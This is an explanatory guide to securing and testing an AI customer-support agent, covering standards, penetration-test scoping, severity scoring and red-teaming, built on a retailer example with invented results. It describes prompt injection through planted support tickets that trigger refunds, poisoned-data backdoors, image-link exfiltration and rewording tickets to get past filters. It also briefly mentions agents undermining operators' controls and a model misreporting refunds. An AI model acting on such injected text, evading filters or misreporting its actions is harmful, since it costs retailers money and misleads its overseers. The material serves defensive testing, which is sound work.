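The assistant can become less secure without any change to it, because researchers keep finding flaws in libraries and attackers keep inventing new methods of attack. In task RV.1.2 of the NIST profile, Booth and colleagues therefore recommend scanning and testing models frequently, mainly through automation with people involved as needed, and auditing them periodically. They leave the intervals to the organisation. Repeating an identical scan can be worthwhile, because a dependency scanner that passed the PDF reader on Monday may flag it on Tuesday if someone has added a new flaw to the list of known flaws. Under RV.1.1, they also recommend monitoring vulnerability and incident databases for problems in machine-learning frameworks and libraries.

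Recommendation PW.8.2.R2 is to retest a model after retraining it or adding a data source. New tickets don't trigger a retest, because they come from a source that the retailer connected at launch. But they arrive every hour, and any of them may contain an injection. The retailer could cover this gap with a scheduled test that places a harmless marked instruction in the ticket store and checks whether the assistant follows it.

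Some changes come from the model's supplier. Under the UK Code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (11.2). They should also help operators evaluate changes, for example by providing preview access and versioned APIs (11.3). A versioned API lets the retailer keep using the version it has tested while it tries the next one, unless the supplier withdraws the old version before the retailer finishes testing.

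People outside these organisations will also find flaws and need somewhere to report them. RV.1.3 covers policies for disclosing and repairing vulnerabilities. Booth and colleagues recommend that these policies include model flaws, and that suppliers tell users what a model's inherent limitations are and how to report security problems. The UK Code requires developers and operators to publish a clear and accessible disclosure policy (6.4).

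A published address for security reports may not be enough. A researcher who gets the support assistant to reveal a stranger's order would probably write to the retailer, but the missing permission check is in the software company's product, and the model's developer may want to know how the injection worked. The retailer therefore needs a contact at the software company, which needs one at the model's developer. The report also has to state the model version, the documents in the assistant's document store and how many attempts succeeded, or an engineer may fail to reproduce the attack and close the case.

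### Why a model flaw is hard to patch

A programmer can fix the missing permission check by adding a few lines to the lookup tool. Every request passes through those lines, so the fix works whatever words the attacker uses, and a short test can confirm it. No single part of the program controls a model's tendency to follow instructions in a ticket. That tendency results from the combined effect of all the weights, and nobody can yet correct it by finding and changing a few of them.

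The software company could train the model further on examples of the attack. The model may then resist those examples but still follow the same attack when it is worded differently. The training may also change unrelated behaviour, such as how readily the model approves legitimate refund requests, so the company has to test the whole assistant again. Under RV.2.2, Booth and colleagues tell organisations to consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model when they plan their response to a vulnerability.

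A backdoor from poisoned data is just as hard to remove. Suppose the software company discovers that 400 of its training conversations came from one attacker. Deleting them from the dataset doesn't change the model's weights. The company has to return to the model it downloaded and fine-tune it again without those conversations, which it can do only if it kept the original model and the rest of the data. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, the company depends on the model's developer, who may never release a corrected version.

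The UK Code requires developers to supply security updates "where possible" (11.1) and to have contingency plans for when they can't (11.1.1). When developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell users (3.2). In practice, the retailer usually contains a model flaw by changing the software around the model, for example by removing a tool, narrowing a permission or adding an approval step. These changes take hours, while retraining might take weeks, but they leave the flaw in the model.

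### When to roll back or switch off

Sometimes containment fails or takes too long. RV.2.2, which the NIST profile rates high priority, recommends setting criteria and processes in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. Booth and colleagues also suggest being ready to stop at any time and to continue operations by other means. If the criteria are set early, staff don't have to weigh lost sales against an uncertain danger during an incident. The retailer's criteria might look like this, with invented thresholds.

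| Event | First action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows one customer another's order | Switch off order lookup | Cause found, permission check repaired, attack repeated without success |
| Daily refunds exceed twice the usual total | Send all refunds to staff | Staff have reviewed the day's refunds and explained the rise |
| Security tests get worse after a model update | Return to the previous version | New version passes the same tests |
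| Attack continues and nobody knows its route | Switch off the assistant; customers use the contact form | Route identified and closed |

A rollback has to restore the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieval index as well as the model, because they may have changed with it and nobody has tested the old model with the new versions. The earlier version may also have flaws, perhaps the ones that prompted the update. If the attack came from a poisoned ticket, restoring only the model will leave that ticket in the store. The UK Code advises operators to ensure that they can restore "a known good state" (5.3.1), which for this assistant means a dated copy of all these parts together.

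Incident guidance for agents is newer and less complete. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA issued in October 2026. They address agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and include shutting down the unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before the agents resume work. The practices are for developers training and evaluating frontier models, so they don't cover a shop's refund assistant, though the retailer could sensibly adopt the rule about confirming containment.

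According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to provide more general guidance by adapting SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, for AI. It is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That division would suit the support assistant, which could pay a wrong refund without being attacked.

### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

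Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which will be binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The Article does not name prompt injection, but inputs designed to cause mistakes plausibly include it.

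The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An assistant that handles parcels and small refunds is in neither category, so Article 15 would not bind the retailer, but it would apply if the software company sold a version that screened job applicants.

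*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), better known as EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted the text on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting standards. Those deadlines apply to the standards bodies, not to retailers. ETSI reminds organisations that they may also have obligations under data protection law. A retailer that holds European customers' names and addresses has those obligations whether or not it follows the standard.

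EN 304 223 grew out of the UK Code. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* describes the British plan to submit the Code and its implementation guide to ETSI as the basis for a global specification. ETSI (2025) released that specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, with 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items. EN 304 223 keeps 13 principles and groups them into secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

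Compliance with the UK Code is voluntary too, even though the Code uses the word "shall". Howell, in *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, explains that this word marks the provisions that the Code requires. An organisation that claims to follow the Code has to meet them, but no law makes it follow the Code. A retailer could make these provisions binding by writing them into its contract with the software company. It would do well to include some provisions that the Code only recommends, such as the use of independent security testers (9.2.1).

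In the United States, NIST is preparing two voluntary documents on the security of AI systems in use. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until the end of January, and planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the examples for the first area include customer service, so the profile would cover the support assistant.

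Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who claim a company was careless. This is credible for a final version, since courts need some measure of reasonable care, but a preliminary draft is a weak basis for such a claim.

The other document is a series of control overlays for NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for any information system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting and modifying controls and adding guidance and specific values. NIST writes that organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them. In October 2026 the project changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays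 for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The planned use cases include a generative assistant and a single agent, and the retailer's system is both.

NIST (2026) set out the method and timetable in an outline in January. NIST maps the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that an organisation with a moderate level of protection should already have, and tailors the selection to each use case. It planned to release public drafts of an introductory volume and an overlay for predictive AI by the end of June 2026. The volume on generative AI, IR 8605B, was to follow, and final versions of the whole series were due in 2027.

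NIST has not posted a generative AI overlay on its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which it last updated on 20 October 2026. The page lists the concept paper of August 2025 and the January outline for predictive AI, but neither of the drafts due by June. A retailer that wants to use SP 800-53 for its assistant therefore has to choose the controls itself. The January outline is a reasonable place to start, because its candidate controls include least privilege, access enforcement, input validation, output filtering, process isolation and penetration testing. Under its guidance on least privilege, an organisation should minimise the access rights of models as well as those of users and services.

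## How a penetration test is scoped and run

A company can adopt every control in the standards and still not know whether those controls hold under attack. A penetration test checks this for one system at one point in time. In the running example, the retailer and the software company hire two outside testers to attack the support assistant before the Christmas rush. The testers attack its first version, whose tools don't have permission checks yet.

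### Agreeing the scope

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, even for a tester with good intentions, so the work begins with written authorisation, which only the system's owner can give. The retailer can permit attacks on its shop, but the assistant runs on the software company's servers, so that company has to sign as well. A short scope for this test might read as follows.

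- Authorisation: The retailer and the software company permit two named testers to attack the assets below from 2 to 13 November.
- Assets: Chat page, contact form, ticket index, order-lookup tool, refund tool and logs.
- Attacker access: A stranger with only the contact form; two customer accounts, A and B, with paid test orders; and the assistant's own credential, for direct tests of the tools and index.
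- Environment: A copy of the live system with the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions, connected to a dummy payment service.
- Third-party services: The payment company, the e-mail provider and other retailers' data are out of bounds.
- Data handling: Invented customers and orders only. A tester who sees a real person's data stops, notes where it appeared and tells the retailer. The testers delete their records 30 days after the retest.
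- Stop conditions: A real payment, traffic to any system outside the scope, or a slowdown of the live shop. Either company can halt the test by telephone.
- Coverage: At least one test for each layer of the system, and 50 fresh conversations for each attack through the chat. The report names anything left untested.

The access testers start with largely determines what they find. The assistant's own credential lets them learn what a tool will allow without having to get the model to request it. The two customer accounts let them check, without involving a real person, whether one customer can reach another's data.

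The copy of the system lets the testers attempt large refunds without losing money. It is useful only if it matches the live version, and copies tend to become outdated. For example, someone may have given the live refund tool wider permissions and forgotten to change the copy, so the testers should compare the settings of the two versions before they start. The stop conditions matter more than usual for an agent because it can act on the outside world. Some tests of AI agents have reached other organisations' systems.

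### When another company hosts the model

The software company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, so its signature covers the model. But many products send each request to a model that another company hosts. The retailer and the software company can't authorise an attack on the host's servers, so the scope has to exclude those servers. The testers can still attack the application, but their prompts pass through the host's service, and its terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards. The testers should read the terms and ask the host for written permission if there is any doubt.

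The host may also suspend an account that sends hundreds of injection attempts. The suspension would take the live assistant offline if it used the same account, so the testers need a separate one. The host may keep copies of the prompts, which is another reason to use invented customers. It may also update the model or its filters during the test, so an attack that worked on Monday could fail on Friday even though the software company had changed nothing. The testers should therefore request a fixed model version where the host offers one, and record the version and time of each attempt.

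When another company hosts the model, the software company can fix its own code but can only report a flaw in the model to the host, so the retest may have to cover only the controls around the model.

### From threat model to attack

Before attacking, the testers draw up a threat model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends listing every agent, tool and data source, every route by which outside text can enter, and every trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system with different levels of trust. The testers turn this list into test cases, each with an attacker, a route and a goal. In one such case, a stranger uses the contact form to try to obtain a customer's address.

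SC Media lists the conventional sequence as reconnaissance, scanning, enumeration, exploitation and post-exploitation. Testers learn what exists, look for known weaknesses, list the accounts and services they can reach, break in through one of them, and find out how far the access extends. SC Media argues that AI testing cannot follow this sequence, because manipulating a model gives nothing like control of a server. That is fair for a model on its own, but this model can request refunds, and the servers, index and PDF reader around it are ordinary software that a tester can attack in the usual way. OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining AI testing with conventional testing. Its example is a server that connects a model to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. The server may have the same database-injection flaws as any website.

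The testers first check that legitimate use works, such as customer A viewing her own order and getting a $38 refund. Without this baseline, they couldn't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

The OWASP AI Exchange then divides an agent into four layers and a retrieval system into five. The support assistant is both an agent and a retrieval system, so its testers cover every layer of each.

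| Layer | What the testers examine | A test on the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: reasoning | Whether hostile text changes what the model tries to do | Press for a refund above $100 over several messages; count the conversations in which the model requests one |
| Agent: tool execution | Whether tools check the requests they receive | Send a $900 refund request straight to the refund tool |
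| Agent: infrastructure | Gateways, keys, credentials and logs | Use the assistant's credential to try to delete the log entry for a test refund |
| Agent: communication between agents | Whether one agent can verify who sent a message | Forge an approval from another agent |
| Retrieval: ingestion | How documents enter, and the programs that read them | Attach a malformed PDF to a ticket and watch whether the reader fails safely |
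| Retrieval: indexing | Who can change the index, and whether it keeps old material | Delete a ticket, then search the index and its caches for the text |
| Retrieval: retrieval | Whether each search respects the user's permissions | Search for customer B's ticket with customer A's credentials |
| Retrieval: prompt assembly | How the software labels and inserts passages | File a ticket whose author field reads "store policy" and inspect the text that the model receives |
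| Retrieval: output | What retrieved text can do once it appears in a reply | Put an image link to the testers' own server in a ticket and see whether the chat page fetches it |

The support assistant has no second agent, so the forged-approval test would apply only if the retailer added one, perhaps to check claims for fraud. The report should mark that layer as absent rather than passed. OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings. If a report omits them, readers could take the absence of findings on PDF attachments as a pass, even though the testers may never have tried one.

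### Searching the index without the model

To test retrieval permissions, the testers log in as customer B and submit a ticket that contains an invented phrase, "copper heron 41". They use the contact form so that the ticket passes through the real pipeline. Pasting it into the index by hand would skip the step that attaches the permission label, which they also need to test.

Next, they search the index directly for the phrase using B's credentials, and this should return the ticket. They then repeat the same search with A's credentials, and this should return nothing. B's search is essential because an empty result for A could also mean that the ticket never reached the index or ranked too low to appear. If A's search returns the ticket, the test has failed.

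Some systems search the whole index under one account with full access, then filter out the passages the user isn't allowed to see. In that case, the testers have to query the filter, and they should also report that anyone who steals the account can read every ticket.

The result is clearer than anything they could learn through the chat window, where an assistant that refuses 50 requests for B's ticket looks the same whether it never received the ticket or received it 50 times and withheld it. In the second case, a single successful prompt injection could expose the ticket.

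### The over-limit refund, from test to retest

The testers create a test order for $1,200 and send the refund tool a request for $900, in the format that the model would use. With a $38 order, the tool might refuse because the refund exceeded the price, and the testers wouldn't learn whether it enforces the $100 limit. A tool that enforces the policy should hold the $900 request for staff. If the tool issues the refund, the limit is only an instruction in the prompt.

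It pays. The testers then try to reach the same flaw as an ordinary customer through the chat. Their entry in the report, with invented results, might read like this:

- Finding: The refund tool pays more than $100 without staff approval.
- Evidence: The tool paid $900 in all five direct requests. Through customer A's chat, 3 of 50 fresh conversations ended in a refund above $100. The appendix lists the messages, model version and times.
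- Cause: The limit is a sentence in the system prompt. No code enforces it.
- Effect: A customer can recover the full price of goods she keeps. The payment company refuses to return more than she paid.
- Fix: The refund tool adds up all refunds on an order and holds any request that would take the total above $100 until an employee approves it.
- Retest: Repeat both tests. Then request $100.01 on one new order, two refunds of $60 on another, and an honest refund of $38.

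The extra requests in the retest reveal incomplete repairs, such as a limit that doesn't count earlier refunds. The legitimate refund shows whether the repair has broken the service.

Suppose the repaired tool holds every request that needs approval, but the model still generates requests for too much money in 4 of 50 conversations. The testers can close the finding because no money leaves without approval. The increase from three to four is chance, since nobody has changed the model. The testers should still record the model's behaviour separately, because it would matter again if someone connected the model to a tool without this check.

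### Rating a flaw that appears in some runs

The entry also needs a severity rating so that the retailer knows what to fix first. Testers have to decide whether odd behaviour counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems (2023) includes an injected instruction that makes a model perform a completely different task, but excludes the injection of irrelevant information. A refund above the limit fits neither case clearly, because paying refunds is the assistant's normal task. A better reason to report it is that it breaks the rule limiting refunds.

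Testers usually rate a flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US-based non-profit. In version 4.0, the tester describes the flaw using metrics such as how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attacker needs and how much harm follows. A fixed method converts these metrics into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 or higher are critical.

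A flaw that works in 3 conversations out of 50 fits better under the metric Attack Requirements than under Attack Complexity. The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), rules out counting attempts under Attack Complexity. For Attack Requirements, the value "None" means that the attacker can expect success in all or most instances. "Present" covers attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's full control and may need several launches. FIRST's example is a race condition, where the attack works only if events happen in the right order. A model's random choice of words is plausibly a condition of the same kind.

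Exploiting the refund flaw requires network access and a customer account, and the harm to integrity is limited. The flaw's CVSS base score is 5.3 (medium) if the Attack Requirements metric is set to None, and 2.3 (low) if it is set to Present. The metric has only these two values, so a flaw that works 3 times in 50 gets the same score as one that works 3 times in 5,000. The report should list the metric values and the number of successes beside the score. OWASP AI Exchange adds that testers shouldn't dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely saw it.

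*Narratives Mislead* (2026) notes that one misread metric can move a score into a different severity band. The study compared language models' ratings of 240 bug bounty reports (flaws reported by outside researchers) with vendor-validated ratings, and found that the models erred in consistent directions. A tester who lets a model fill in the metrics should check each one, because averaging over many findings won't cancel these errors.

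Older versions of the CVSS severity scale fit AI worse. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) used version 3.1 and reports that it gave distinct attacks on language models similar exploitability scores. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated attacks with both version 3.1 and OWASP's Risk Rating, which takes the attacker's skill into account, and one attack was rated medium under CVSS but low under OWASP. Even version 4.0 leaves out the number of customers affected and the money lost, which is most of the harm for a refund tool. FIRST tells organisations to weigh both factors separately.

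### Scores designed for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The tester gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including autonomy, the power of its tools, the variability of its behaviour, and memory. The formula is:

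AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

Here B is the CVSS 4.0 base score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak existing controls to 0.67 for strong ones.

The support assistant might get full marks for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving variably. It might get half marks for its narrow tools, limited context, partial logs and short memory, and nothing for the other three factors, which would make F 5. With T at 0.97 and M at 1, a base score of 5.3 becomes 7.6 (high) and a base score of 2.3 becomes 6.0 (medium), so the earlier choice about Attack Requirements still decides the severity band.

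The formula has no term for an attack's measured success rate, although OWASP says that agents require a shift from exploitability to probability. Its variability factor describes the agent in general and does not measure how often a particular attack works. If an assessor judges the controls strong, the formula multiplies the score by 0.67. This caps the score at 6.7, so the assessor cannot rate any flaw above medium. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that the designers agreed on and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

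The first eight worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end with scores between 8.9 and 10.0, seven of them critical. High scores are expected because OWASP chose severe scenarios and assumed weak controls. But OWASP tells users to treat scores within one band as equivalent and never to average them, so a team with seven critical findings would get little help in choosing where to start.

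*SkillVetBench* (2026) tests another proposal, SARS, on skills, the add-on packages that extend an agent. SARS uses a language model as a judge to rate each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Skills that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of only 1.84, yet the judge called them suspicious. *SkillVetBench* presents this as proof of the judge's value. The disagreement shows that the two methods measure different things, but only a record of actual harm could show which is right.

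OWASP AI Exchange uses four questions instead of a formula to assess an agent flaw: how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. In the refund flaw, the agent acts on its own and the money may be hard to recover, but the effect doesn't persist or spread. These answers are less precise than a score of 7.6, but probably more useful for deciding whether to switch off the refund tool immediately.

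### Findings and repairs across thousands of tests

Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, publishes yearly figures on what its testers find. *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, covers more than 16,500 of these tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cyentia calls its analysis independent, but Cobalt is its partner and supplied all the test data. Nobody has confirmed the figures against another company's records. Cobalt also benefits when AI applications look dangerous, and it urges companies to build a dedicated AI testing practice in *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), a marketing page. The organisations in the data are Cobalt's clients, not a random sample of companies that use AI. They may be more careful than most, or may have hired testers because they were already worried.

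Cobalt's testers rated 32 per cent of findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, against 12 per cent across all tests. These figures are shares of findings and do not count serious flaws per application, so they do not establish the claim Cobalt draws from them on its marketing page, that AI applications produce high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. If testers recorded fewer minor faults in AI applications, the high-risk share would rise even if they found no more serious ones. The share also depends on severity ratings, and testers have no settled way to rate flaws that appear only in some runs.

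The fix rate is more worrying. Clients had resolved 38 per cent of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test, though up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Cyentia reports that a typical organisation resolves 86 per cent of its high-risk findings, but the 38 per cent appears to pool findings from all clients, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The previous year's figures allow a closer comparison. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* put unresolved serious findings of all kinds at 31 per cent, so 69 per cent were resolved, compared with 21 per cent for generative AI. Small differences in counting cannot explain a gap that wide, at least among Cobalt's clients.

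In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes the low fix rate largely to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often cannot repair. This explanation is consistent with how hard models are to patch, especially hosted ones. But the rate would also be low if clients neglected faults in their own code, such as a missing refund limit, and a single percentage cannot distinguish between these causes. Some AI findings may also be too recent for clients to have addressed.

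Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives a median time to fix high-risk findings of 39 days per organisation, while many organisations aim for seven. The best performers close half of these findings in 10 days, and the slowest tenth take 249 days. These times cover every type of test. For AI findings, clients have resolved only 38 per cent of the serious ones.

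Buyers seldom ask vendors for evidence of security testing. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, writes that 86 per cent of organisations deploy vendors' tools without proof of it. Before buying a support assistant, a retailer could ask for the latest test report, a list of what the testers left out, and the retest date.

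## How AI red teaming is scoped and run

A penetration tester usually checks each part of a system for vulnerabilities, while a red team more often starts from a harm the owner fears and looks for any way to cause it. The worst harms from the retailer's support assistant probably involve money or customers' addresses, so a red team would start with those.

Microsoft's red team first identifies the possible impacts, then traces the paths an attacker could take to reach them. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this order makes an operation more likely to produce useful findings. Testers who start from a favourite technique may prove that it works on a model without learning whether it could hurt anyone.

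### From a feared harm to a testable objective

"The assistant might give money away" is too vague to test, because two people could watch the same conversation and disagree about whether it happened. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack by listing the system under attack, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. The retailer can fill in most of this description before the exercise starts. The system is the assistant with its ticket store and refund tool, the actor is a customer with one paid order, and the impact is a refund she isn't owed. The testers then have to discover the weakness and the technique that exploits it.

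A testable objective would be to make the assistant refund an order that arrived intact, using only text in a customer ticket, while it is chatting with a different customer. Testers can check the payment records to see whether the refund was issued.

Microsoft's team imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident, as well as attackers. For example, a customer might paste the shop's refund policy into her support ticket, and the assistant might later treat it as an instruction to pay someone.

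Most owners worry about more risks than they can test. Bullwinkel and colleagues choose among them by considering what the system can do and where people use it. Testing a small model with attacks written in an encoding it can't read would waste time. The same model carries much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a story. The retailer should therefore test how the assistant handles refunds and addresses before testing whether it can be rude.

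### Testers, access, budget and success criteria

OWASP AI Exchange recommends a team with expertise in both machine learning and attacking software. For systems with retrieval, it also recommends expertise in search engineering, because many failures in those systems come from faulty permissions or document processing, which testers who only write prompts won't notice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding psychologists or sociologists to test for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists for weapons. It also recommends protecting testers from disturbing material and offering them help afterwards. The refund exercise needs someone from the retailer who knows when staff would really pay a claim.

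A retailer hiring an outside team may struggle to tell skilled testers from a company that runs a packaged set of jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for buyers. Good signs include reproducible tests that span several messages, new findings from attacks written for the customer's system, and a person who verifies each serious finding. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that examine only what the model writes. Testing only the model's output would rule out a vendor for the refund objective, because the harm occurs in the payment system.

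Testers should attack with the same access as the actor, which here is the contact form and one customer account. They should be able to observe much more, including the logs, so that they can see where an attack fails. The retailer could also give them the system prompt to save days of guessing, but the report should then state that the attack assumes the actor already has the prompt.

What a failed attack shows depends on how much time and effort the team put into it. If two people find no way to get a refund in three days, a patient thief might still find one in a month. The team should record its hours and number of attempts, and agree in advance what counts as success. For this objective, one confirmed refund could be enough to show that the attack works, while the success rate helps the retailer decide how urgently to fix the weakness.

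Staff may also be in scope. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue can lead reviewers to approve a bad request. The retailer can't tell its reviewers the day of the test if it wants to see how they normally behave, so a manager has to authorise the test and make sure nobody is punished for the result.

### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP (2025) published a first guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment, so some details may have changed before release.

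1. Planning: The team sets objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees rules of engagement, which state what testers may do.
2. Reconnaissance: Testers learn about the system's design, behaviour and defences. For example, the way it refuses a request may reveal which family of models it uses.
3. Attack surface mapping: They chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then mark known threats on the chart to produce a test plan.
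4. Exploitation: They carry out the attacks, which the manual groups by the harm each one aims at.
5. Persistence: They check whether a compromise outlasts one chat session, and whether it can lead to actions that the system should not allow.
6. Impact assessment: They establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. Reporting: They score the results so that others can reproduce them, and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
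8. Remediation: They give the defenders a way to detect each confirmed attack and add it to the automated tests that run when the software changes.

For the support assistant, persistence deserves more testing time than its place in the list suggests, because a planted ticket keeps affecting the assistant until someone deletes it.

The first edition of the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes a similar progression within the attack phase. Testers develop attack scenarios, try individual prompts, and then attack the whole system. A later edition provides for red teaming both before and after release. The agreement between these guides suggests that practitioners find the sequence workable, but it does not show that teams following it find more flaws. NeuralTrust also has an interest in the manual's success, because the appendix features one of its own attack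 techniques.

### Testing for a refund triggered by a ticket

OWASP AI Exchange's procedure for prompt-injection tests adds detail to the exploitation phase. Suppose the software company has fixed the $100 refund limit since the penetration test, but the refund tool still doesn't check whose order it is refunding. The red team tests a copy of the live system with a dummy payment service. Customer A has a $60 order that arrived intact, and customer B has bought a kettle.

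The testers first collect known injection attacks from a public repository or a testing tool and check that the set covers the main strategies. They set aside any attack whose success the retailer would accept, such as one that makes the assistant write a silly poem, but keep it in case the retailer becomes less tolerant.

Next, the testers tailor the attacks. A general collection contains nothing about this shop's refunds, so they write tickets that look like ordinary complaints about a kettle but aim to trigger a refund on A's order. OWASP AI Exchange calls tailoring a creative process that requires an understanding of the system. Tailoring probably takes most of a skilled tester's time, and a vendor with only a packaged set of prompts skips it.

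Each attack then needs a detector, an automatic check that shows whether the attack succeeded. The assistant's reply is unreliable evidence, since a model can report a refund it never requested or request one without mentioning it. OWASP AI Exchange notes that effects outside the model can usually be detected more reliably where they occur. The detector for this objective therefore searches the dummy payment service for a refund on A's order during B's conversation. Some harms leave no such record, so a person or another model has to judge the output.

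The testers submit each ticket through the contact form, as the penetration testers did, because the attack has to enter by the indirect route. They then log in as B and ask an ordinary question about a broken kettle. If they copied the ticket's wording into the question, the ticket would almost certainly rank first in the search, and the test would exaggerate the danger. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing documents that rank low, because search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

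If a filter catches a ticket, the testers vary its wording and format to measure how much effort it takes to get past the filter. OWASP AI Exchange gives this effort little weight in the final judgement. Attackers can obtain the same tools for producing variations, so a filter that stops only the original wording won't deter anyone who makes an effort.

Finally, the testers repeat the attack in fresh conversations, with A's order reset each time. They should also run the same conversations with an ordinary ticket in place of the planted one. If the assistant refunded A's order in those too, the planted text wouldn't be the cause. The results might look like these invented ones.

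| Stage | Evidence | Planted ticket | Ordinary ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket enters the index | Index record | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval places it in the model's input | Log of retrieved passages | 62 of 100 conversations | 60 of 100 |
| The model requests a refund on A's order | Log of tool requests | 9 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| The tool pays | Dummy payment record | 9 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The attack success rate is 9 per cent across all conversations, or 15 per cent across those in which the ticket reached the model. The first figure is more useful to the retailer, and the second to an engineer comparing models. The refund tool stopped none of the nine requests. The manual also includes pass@k as a metric, here the chance of at least one successful attack in k attempts. If conversations are independent, the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one refund when ten customers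 ask about kettles.

### Judging and reporting the result

Under the OWASP AI Exchange's procedure, a system fails the test if an attack's harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. Testers should assume that attackers know the attacks in the test set, so the likelihood of an indirect attack depends on whether someone can discover the route and plant the text unnoticed. In the retailer's case, anyone can use the contact form.

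The loss on this order is only $60, but a thief can place more orders. The refund also appears in B's conversation, so the retailer may suspect the wrong customer. OWASP AI Exchange allows an owner to accept the risk if the attack sets off an alert and the response is fast enough. An alert that staff read the next morning would help only if they could still cancel the payment.

The report should give the objective, A's access, the route from contact form to payment, the evidence for each stage, and the versions and settings in use. The ticket's text should go in a restricted appendix, because it will work on the live assistant until the flaw is fixed. The report should also list anything the testers did not try, as in a penetration test.

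The attack succeeded because the index mixes different customers' tickets, the model follows instructions in them, and the tool refunds any order. The quickest fix is to have the refund tool check that the order belongs to the customer in the chat, but a planted ticket could still trigger a refund that customer isn't owed on their own order. Keeping raw tickets out of the index, or requiring staff to check a damage claim before a refund is issued, would prevent most such cases.

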